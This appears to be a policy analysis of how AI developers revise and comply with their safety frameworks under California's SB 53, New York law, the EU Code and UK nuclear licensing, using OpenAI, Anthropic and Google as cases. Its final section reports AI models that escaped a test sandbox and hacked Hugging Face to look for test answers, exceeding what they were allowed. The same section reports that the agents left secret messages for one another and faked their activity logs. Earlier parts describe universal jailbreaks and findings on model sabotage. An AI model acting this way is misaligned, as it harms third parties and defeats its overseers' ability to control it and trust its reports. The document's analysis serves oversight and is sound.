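Suppose an AI company cuts the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities from 40 people to 10. If its framework says only that "a dedicated team" runs the tests, the text is still accurate and SB 53 does not require the company to publish anything. Under Condition 36, a nuclear licensee making a similar cut would first have to show that ten people could do the work. The EU Code falls between the two. Signatories must keep their frameworks up to date and describe in them who is responsible for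 managing risk, but the AI Office has no specific power to halt a reorganisation.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it explained the most disputed addition, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer.

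OpenAI reasons that once a dangerous system is widely available, a second company's safeguards prevent less harm, because a criminal can use the first system. This is correct but incomplete. OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, and the last condition is weaker than it looks. If several companies had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of a less careful rival, and safeguards across the industry could end up close to those of its least careful member without any company breaking its commitments.

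The revision also reduced the framework's four risk levels to two, High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, conceded that the Low and Medium levels had arguably had no practical effect, but argued that they had helped people think about how models compared. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet said how it would respond to the Critical thresholds.

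No AI law could have prevented OpenAI from changing its framework in April 2025, because SB 53 was still a bill and the EU's duties didn't begin until that August. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to publish the new version with a justification, which it did anyway.

The missing detail began to matter in August 2026, when OpenAI found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would build on the framework and extend beyond it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023, which suggests that the 2025 revision left much of the original in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet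 the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

This time the change was towards greater caution, and OpenAI changed its practice before it changed the text of its framework. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and extended its monitoring, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

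In its separate legal framework, OpenAI also calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory" and warns that they may change substantially. The warning has little legal effect in California, where OpenAI could change the tiers without having given it.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy much more often, and it publishes marked-up copies showing most of the changes. The table below draws on Anthropic's log (Anthropic, 2026) and leaves out the original policy of September 2023 and version 3.4 of July 2026.

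| Version | Date | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Interval between evaluations extended from three months to six | Looser on timing |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; threshold for automated AI research split in two | Mostly stricter |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from a security standard | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Commitment to pause removed; risk reports and public safety goals added | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
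| 3.1 | April 2026 | Threshold for automated AI research defined more clearly | Clarification |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Trustees who help choose Anthropic's board gain powers over external review | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised | Hard to tell |

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is a set of protections for models above certain danger thresholds, and its security half is meant to stop people stealing the model. The only attackers it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic made a small change in version 2.2 of its framework, widening the exclusion to cover sophisticated insiders in general and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard.

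Anthropic called this revision minor. That may be fair, since few companies could reliably stop a skilled employee backed by a government. But the revision narrowed the standard just before Anthropic first had to meet it. If SB 53 had covered the policy, Anthropic itself would have initially decided whether this "minor" revision was material.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy was openly a major change. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as implicitly requiring Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will follow some of the stricter recommendations only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing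 the same.

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it feared that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", so its decision rested on a harm it thought might occur later.

Critics objected that Anthropic's promise had never been conditional. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees talking about revising the policy as they learned more, but never about following it only if other companies adopted something similar. The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

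SB 53 was in force by then, but it bound Anthropic only to its separate compliance framework. Even if the promise had been in that document, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic (2026) published its reasons on the day the new policy took effect.

The publicity had some effect. Within six weeks, version 3.1 clarified two passages that readers had questioned and stated more plainly that Anthropic remained free to pause, but it did not restore the commitment.

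### Google DeepMind's updates

Google DeepMind, too, warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, since protection by one company does little if the others provide none. In September 2025 it made the framework stricter by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, was stricter about security and early warnings but vaguer about people's roles. Google appears to use this document to comply with SB 53, so the law probably required it to justify any material change, but would not have stopped it from making the roles vaguer. Vague roles also make later changes easier, because a company that has not named who can block a release can give that power to someone else without revising its framework.

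### A threshold weakened two days before release

Suppose that Alder, the more careful of the two invented developers in the previous section, has a new model that adds 35 percentage points. Its threshold for strong safeguards is 10. Birch's model is already on sale, so instead of spending two months on filters, Alder raises its threshold to 40 points on Monday and releases the model on Wednesday.

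In California, Alder has probably not broken the law. It followed its framework as it stood on Wednesday, and it has until about four weeks after the release to publish the new version and its justification. But it must publish a summary of its test results by Wednesday, so an alert reader could compare the 35 points with the old threshold on Alder's website and ask questions.

The Attorney General could argue that the old threshold still applied, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish the framework it must comply with, and on Wednesday the published threshold was 10. Alder would answer that the law allows 30 days to publish a modification, which implies that a modification can take effect before it is published. A court might accept either reading. Alder could avoid the dispute by putting the new version on its website on Monday morning.

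Alder could also have restricted itself by promising in its framework to give 60 days' notice of any change, including a change to the notice period. Raising the threshold on Monday would then have violated the framework. Such a promise would be enforceable under SB 53, but the law does nothing to encourage developers to make one. The result in New York would be the same unless the new office had made a rule requiring earlier publication.

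In the EU, Alder would have until the following Monday, five days after the release, to give the AI Office the new version. The Code does not make clear whether its deadline for finalising a framework, two weeks before release, also applies to a revised one. If it does, Alder would have to delay the release by nearly two weeks, and the AI Office would have at least a week before release to read the changelog and object. In either case, the AI Office could ask Alder why the revision accepted 35 points, which Alder had treated as dangerous the day before.

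A nuclear licensee could not do this with a limit that ONR had approved, and ONR could halt a change to any other limit.

### Quick revision and weak commitments

Developers have good reasons to want frameworks they can revise quickly. OpenAI wrote most of its thresholds before any model could reach them, so some of the details were bound to be wrong. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, used different autonomy tests from those it had specified, and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

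SB 53 already encourages developers to write vague frameworks, and they would have more reason to do so if correcting an impractical deadline required a long approval process. Easy revision helps by making specific promises less risky.

A safety threshold has little effect until a model reaches it. While a company's models are far below the threshold, the company can comply with almost no effort, and outsiders learn little from its compliance. Compliance suddenly becomes difficult when a finished model reaches the threshold and a rival may be about to release its own. If the company can revise the threshold at that point, the threshold will do little to constrain it when the public most needs protection. The company may sincerely believe that the old threshold was too strict, but its wish to release the model gives it a strong motive to believe so.

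Companies sometimes hold back without a binding promise. On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is evidence against the most cynical reading of the February rewrite. But the pause covers general release, whereas the old promise covered training, and Anthropic can end the pause whenever it chooses.

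Developers have a much stronger case for acting quickly when they tighten a framework than when they loosen it. OpenAI added its new monitoring in August 2026 without first rewriting its framework, and no law would have made it wait. A required delay that applied only to changes that weaken safeguards would not have slowed it down. If the old rule really was too strict, such a delay would mean that a useful model reached people later, but the developer could shorten that wait by proposing the change before the model was ready.

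Someone would also have to decide which changes weaken a framework. This is easy when a developer removes a promise to pause, but harder with Anthropic's version 3.3, which revised a weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". A reader would need to know a good deal about biological weapons to tell whether the new wording covers more or fewer dangerous models. ONR's inspectors can challenge a nuclear licensee's classification of a change, but nobody in California has the job of challenging a developer's.

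## How anyone checks that a developer follows its framework

To find out whether a developer has kept its promises, outsiders depend on what it publishes, what it sends to the state, and what its employees are willing to report. California's SB 53 did not create an inspectorate, and no official in the state has the routine job of visiting a developer, reading its test logs and comparing them with its framework.

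### Transparency reports

California requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller developer's report covers little more than the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to meet its framework's requirements. The developer can include all this in its system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model.

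The summary of other steps is the most useful part for checking compliance, because a reader can compare it with the framework. But if a developer commits to nine safeguards in its framework and describes eight in the summary, it may have violated the framework or may just have left one out of the summary. Redactions also make checking harder, because SB 53 gives nobody a routine right to see the unredacted text, although the Attorney General could presumably obtain it in an investigation.

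A developer doesn't have to issue a transparency report until it makes the model available to a third party, which leaves a significant gap because its own staff can use a powerful model for months beforehand. An unreleased OpenAI model got into outside systems during internal cyber tests in 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

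### Confidential summaries of internal use

A large developer sends Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. Cal OES does not have to approve the schedule. Unless its framework commits it to a certain number of assessments, a developer can carry out few and so have little to summarise.

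It is unclear what Cal OES does with the summaries it receives. SB 53 requires it to review the incident reports that developers send it, but not the summaries. Its annual anonymised reports will cover only incidents. The law lets Cal OES and the Attorney General pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries.

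A summary might explain how a model could evade the systems that monitor it, which is a good reason to keep the summaries secret. Cal OES therefore has to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. But no official has a duty to read the summaries and respond, even though one could do so without making them public. If a developer wrote that its newest internal model had a worrying chance of escaping its control, both parties would have complied with the law once the developer sent the summary and Cal OES stored it safely.

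### False statements

SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including a large developer's statements about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. This matters because the public learns most of what it knows about compliance from the developer itself.

The good-faith exception applies only if the developer believed the statement and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a manager wrongly tells the press office that the company ran every test in its framework, and the company announces this. The company believed the statement, but whether it was reasonable probably depends on whether anyone should have checked with the people who ran the tests.

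The exception applies only to statements. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, and the text contains no good-faith defence to it. A developer that sincerely misreads its own framework could therefore break the law even if it is innocent of misleading the public.

### Employees who report problems

An employee on a testing team would often be the first to know that a developer had skipped a test. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting either a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

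In court, the employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The weakness of the whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That includes someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities, but probably not an engineer who maintains the computers and notices that the tests never ran. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

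California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of law, and SB 53 explicitly preserves that protection for employees outside its own narrow definition. An engineer whom SB 53 doesn't cover therefore still has some protection when reporting that a developer has broken its framework. The narrow definition does more harm when a developer is doing something dangerous but legal, which is quite possible because SB 53 does not require frameworks to be adequate. A tester who thinks the company's threshold is far too lax can take that concern to the Attorney General under SB 53, but an engineer with the same concern may have no protection. Even if the tester reports it, the Attorney General may find no violation to penalise.

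The law protects employees who report a problem to the Attorney General, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with the authority to deal with it. It does not list Cal OES or the press as protected channels.

### Access in New York and the EU

New York's new office won't learn from disclosure statements whether a developer ran its tests. But the office exists to oversee these companies and can require additional reports. With good rules and technically skilled staff, it could become much better informed than Cal OES.

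In the EU, the AI Office can check a signatory's model report and has the power to investigate beyond it. The signatory must normally supply the report by the time it places the model on the market. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI treats this report and California's transparency report as the same kind of document, and decides at least every six months whether to update such a report for its most capable models. But the EU report must include the justification for accepting the risk and random samples of test outputs, and California requires neither.

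The AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient or if the office wants to investigate systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through the programming interface or other technical means. An independent scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by alerting the office to a risk. Neither American state explicitly gave any official the power to test a model.

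The AI Office began in August 2026 with written questions. That is a normal first step, but the answers are still the company's own description of what it does.

### Records, committees and inspectors at a nuclear site

Condition 6 of the British nuclear licence requires the licensee to make adequate records to show that it complies with the other conditions. If an inspector asks for the log of last March's daily gauge checks and the licensee has none, it has broken Condition 6, even if staff did check the gauge every day. SB 53 has no general duty to keep test records, so a developer that could not show which tests it ran would be in legal difficulty only if its framework promised such records or the Attorney General could prove that it had skipped the tests.

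Under Condition 13, ONR approves the terms of reference of the licensee's nuclear safety committee and receives each member's qualifications and work history. If ONR objects to a member, the licensee must remove that person. ONR can also ask for the papers the committee considered. The licensee must report any advice it intends to reject, so ONR learns of a serious internal disagreement in time to act.

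No law gives officials access to the minutes of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. California has come closer to meeting Condition 13 through an agreement that binds only OpenAI than through SB 53. The agreement, made when Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, required an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

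ONR's inspectors can also enter a site at any reasonable time, examine equipment, copy documents and question staff. In the earlier fuel pond example, an inspector might read the water-level log, look at the gauge, and ask the operator on duty what she would do if the level dropped. If she doesn't know, the instruction isn't working, even if it is well written.

Inspectors see only a sample of what happens on a site, and a licensee can prepare for a visit it knows about. But a licensee that doesn't know which log the inspector will pick has a reason to keep them all in order. Much the same method would work at an AI company. An inspector could choose one test that the framework requires, read the raw outputs, rerun part of the test, and ask whoever approved the result why they considered it good enough.

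### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived its developers or sabotaged their work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026) set out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

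The dispute is about three passages in the framework OpenAI published in April 2025. Two are in the same table row, under High cybersecurity capability. The third is in another table, in the row for long-range autonomy, which roughly means a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

| Passage | What it provides | Which side it helps |
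|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity row, safeguards column | Requires High-standard safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project |
| Cybersecurity row, risk column | Describes the danger of a model bypassing OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |
| Long-range autonomy row | Requires a report on misalignment safeguards if the model has High or Critical capability in any tracked category | Neither, clearly |

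The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one. The requirements column contains no condition about autonomy, and a reader looking up what OpenAI must do at the High level would look there. OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a safeguard exists to reduce a risk, and the risk column ties this risk to autonomy. The autonomy row does not settle the matter for OpenAI. It would not be redundant even if High cybersecurity capability were enough by itself, because it also covers biological and chemical capability, for which the first table requires only security controls and protection against misuse.

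When the framework came out, before the dispute, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. So at least one close reader had already interpreted the rule as the Midas Project did, but had found it not entirely clear.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It had already addressed the wording in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release. OpenAI wrote in a note there that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that High cybersecurity capability was enough to require these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this more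 explicit in future versions.

The reply depends on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for it and had relied on proxies. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

The other evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, a security company, but OpenAI's own tests on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

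OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It could not rule out that the model had High cybersecurity capability, so it applied the safeguards against misuse. It was also unsure whether the model had long-range autonomy, but it relied on the lack of evidence and did not apply the misalignment safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would have needed those safeguards even on its own reading of the rule.

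There was little dispute that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards against misalignment for internal use. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way that would be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. So if the framework did require such safeguards, OpenAI's best argument was probably that its use of the model was not "large-scale".

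OpenAI could perhaps have avoided the problem within its own rules. Its framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" as one claim a company can use to show that a misaligned model would be safe. OpenAI could have accepted that the rule applied, made that claim in a safeguards report, and had the Safety Advisory Group review it. It would then have had to defend the evidence about autonomy in a formal document, instead of using it to show that no document was necessary.

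Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 sets such a low floor.

### No public answer

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public finding on the allegation appears to have followed. Prosecutors normally stay silent, and the office may have investigated and decided that OpenAI had a reasonable case. But other developers still do not know how the state would interpret an unclear framework.

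The office has been preparing for more AI work. In February 2026, The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* quoted Bonta as saying the office was "beefing up" its in-house expertise. Shopifreaks reported that in September he opened an investigation of OpenAI over a different event, the Hugging Face intrusion.

The disputed rule does not appear in the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's framework under SB 53 since May. In it, OpenAI promises to implement "appropriate safety mitigations" and covers internal use "in some cases" where a model might get around oversight. If OpenAI released a similar model now, it could argue that the old rule was part of a voluntary policy. The new wording would also give a watchdog much less to check OpenAI's conduct against.

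A similar dispute arose in July over the next threshold, Critical. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face intrusion, Calvin and Johnston both argued that the models involved seemed to have met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. Outsiders again had a plausible reading of the text, but OpenAI had the test results and the authority to decide what they meant.

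The intrusion supports having a rule on safeguards for internal deployment, because it shows that a model in internal use can cause harm outside the company, which those safeguards are supposed to prevent. It does not prove that OpenAI broke its rule in February, since different models were involved.

### Why ambiguity favours the author

A developer decides what the rules in its own framework mean while preparing a release, and outsiders can object only afterwards. The developer also knows things that critics usually don't and that would help settle a dispute, such as what the drafters intended and how widely staff were using the model. If the case reaches court, the Attorney General has to show that the developer failed to comply, which is harder when the rule is unclear.

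Contract law has a partial remedy for ambiguous terms. If other methods of interpretation fail, a court can read such a term against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. A judge might apply the same idea to a framework. SB 53 does not tell judges to do so, and its instruction to construe the law liberally applies to the statute, not to documents that companies write under it. A company could object that a civil penalty requires fair warning, but this objection is weak when the company wrote the rule itself.

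At a nuclear site, the same ambiguity would count against the licensee. Suppose a pond's operating instructions could mean that staff must top up the water whenever it falls to four metres, or only if a pump has also failed. An inspector would not need to work out which meaning the licensee intended, because an instruction that staff could read in two ways on a matter of safety is probably inadequate, and ONR could require the licensee to rewrite it. In California, the Attorney General would have to win the argument about what a developer's framework meant.

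The transparency rules did work in one respect. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published its framework and a system card detailed enough to compare with it, including the awkward note about the wording. A less candid company might have left the note out, and outsiders might not have noticed the discrepancy.

### Outside testers

Several outside organisations tested GPT-5.3-Codex or its safeguards before release, and OpenAI published some unflattering results. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets around a model's safeguards on many requests. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests. Other testers, working for OpenAI, found six complete universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones. OpenAI said it would fix the jailbreaks these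 testers found, but concluded that they should not block the release, given the other layers of protection.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotage than any model it had tested before. It noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI made that kind of argument about autonomy. But Apollo's tests used short tasks in which it told the model to commit sabotage, so they provide little direct evidence about long-range autonomy or whether the model would commit sabotage unprompted.

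These tests gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. But none of the testers had the authority to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI chose whether to involve them. Its Preparedness Framework provides for third-party testing if OpenAI considers it warranted, and "when available and feasible". In California, a developer has to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can report that none were. The EU Code makes independent evaluation the default and lists exceptions.

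### What an audit can check

Unlike testers, who examine a model, auditors would examine the company. They could read the minutes of the Safety Advisory Group, find out how many employees were using GPT-5.3-Codex, and check whether the tests in the system card took place as described. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits, but the legislature removed the provision before passing the bill.

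Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the law with California's and New York's as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. If developers still write their own frameworks, auditors checking compliance will mostly be holding them to rules they chose themselves.

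A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting standards that someone else wrote. If each company could write its own standards, it could count sales it hoped to make next year as this year's revenue, and an honest auditor would have to confirm that it had followed its standards. The audit would catch a company that broke its own rule, but it would not protect investors from a misleading rule.

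The two invented developers from earlier show the same problem. Birch would get a clean audit report because it followed its own lax threshold of 60 points. Alder would not, because it stopped its promised testing a week early, even though it built strong safeguards. A customer who read only these reports would probably think Birch was the safer company.

To judge whether a framework is adequate, an auditor needs a standard for deciding whether 60 points is a sensible threshold. The vetoed bill SB 1047 would have supplied one by requiring developers to take reasonable care. It would also have required yearly audits of compliance with its duties, so an auditor would have had to consider whether a developer's precautions were reasonable, as well as whether the developer had carried them out.

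Audits that check only compliance are still worth having, because they would discourage developers from skipping tests and give the Attorney General evidence that is now very hard to get. They would be more useful if auditors had to report any rule too unclear to check. An auditor who flagged the cybersecurity row in OpenAI's framework in late 2025 could have prevented a lot of argument in February. But audits might also give developers another reason to write vague rules.

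Auditors also need some independence, because an auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Two California measures of 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, deal with the people who check developers. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. That could make audits more honest, but it would not give auditors a standard for judging a framework.

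As introduced, SB 813 would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI developers and models, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries. Each certifier would have to decide how much safety is enough, so certification could work as a privately run adequacy test. Developers might, however, shop around for the most lenient certifier. The state could prevent this by withdrawing a lax certifier's designation, but only if its officials could recognise a lax standard.

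## Incident reports, stop orders and penalties

A frontier developer in California must report every "critical safety incident" to Cal OES, but many of the things that can go wrong with a model do not count as one. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

1. someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
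3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three apply only once harm has occurred, while the fourth covers a warning sign. If thieves copied all of a developer's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to report the theft.

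The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline may not apply when a warning would be most useful, before anyone is hurt. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and gets into the system that runs a hospital's ventilators, but has not yet harmed a patient. The third definition of a critical safety incident requires an injury, and the fourth requires deception. If the agent deceived nobody, there is arguably no critical safety incident yet, so the 24-hour rule does not apply. A court might stretch the wording to avoid this result, and any sensible developer would call the hospital anyway.

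The report can be brief. It gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer does not have to explain the cause or how it will prevent a repetition. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but SB 53's penalties apply only to large ones.

### Deadlines in New York and the EU

New York will require reports of the same four kinds of incident, but with a much shorter deadline. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Because of the second trigger, a developer cannot put off the deadline by prolonging its investigation. In an emergency, the developer must also alert law enforcement or a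 public safety agency within 24 hours.

The EU's Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. One reason to allow less time for a cybersecurity breach than for a death is that a cyberattack may still be spreading when the developer finds out about it.

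The Code also calls for much more information than California does, including the chain of events, the signatory's response and an analysis of the root cause. The signatory can send the basic facts first. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that.

| | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Who can widen the list |
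|---|---|---|---|
| California | Four kinds of incident, three of which require harm | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | The legislature |
| New York, from 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | The legislature; the new office can add reporting requirements |
| EU Code | Serious harm, disruption or cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The drafters of the Code, though Article 55 applies regardless |
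| UK nuclear licence | Whatever the conditions, ONR or the licensee specify | Set in the licensee's arrangements | ONR |

### Condition 7 and the open list

Condition 7 of the nuclear licence requires adequate arrangements for the "notification, recording, investigation and reporting" of incidents on the site. According to ONR's handbook, the arrangements must cover incidents that other licence conditions require the licensee to report, any that ONR specifies, and any others the licensee considers necessary, so there is no fixed list. If a new kind of fault appeared at one plant, ONR could make it reportable at every licensed site without waiting for Parliament.

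Several other conditions lead to reports under this one, even when nobody has been injured. Under Condition 23, if the person supervising an operation notices anything suggesting that its safety may be affected, the licensee must act on it and then record, investigate and report it. A sticking gauge in the fuel pond would be enough. Condition 34 requires the licensee to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that radioactive material cannot leak without being detected, so failing to notice a leak can itself be a breach.

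California has no comparable way to respond to a new kind of incident, although a spokesperson for Governor Newsom told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." The Department of Technology's annual review covers only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident. Cal OES can make rules that let developers comply by following an equivalent federal reporting scheme, but it cannot add to the list of incidents.

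### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested internally how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them. The models escaped that environment and reached the internet. They apparently inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

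About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to California's later complaint against OpenAI, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets but that no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications were affected.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. Some days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack, OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

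METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then examined the models' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. Their report, published in late August, found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. It covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers had also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. Outsiders therefore learned much more about what the models did than about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

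### Was it a critical safety incident?

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a State Assembly hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later added that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. As Mission Local reported them, neither statement explained which part of the law's definition the intrusion did not meet. The law's text clearly supports Cal OES on three of the four kinds of incident.

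| Kind of incident | What fits | What is missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with model weights | The agents gained unauthorized access to another company's systems | Nobody has reported access to a frontier model's weights, or an injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight, by models that had evaded control | Harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
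| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of its models | Death or bodily injury |
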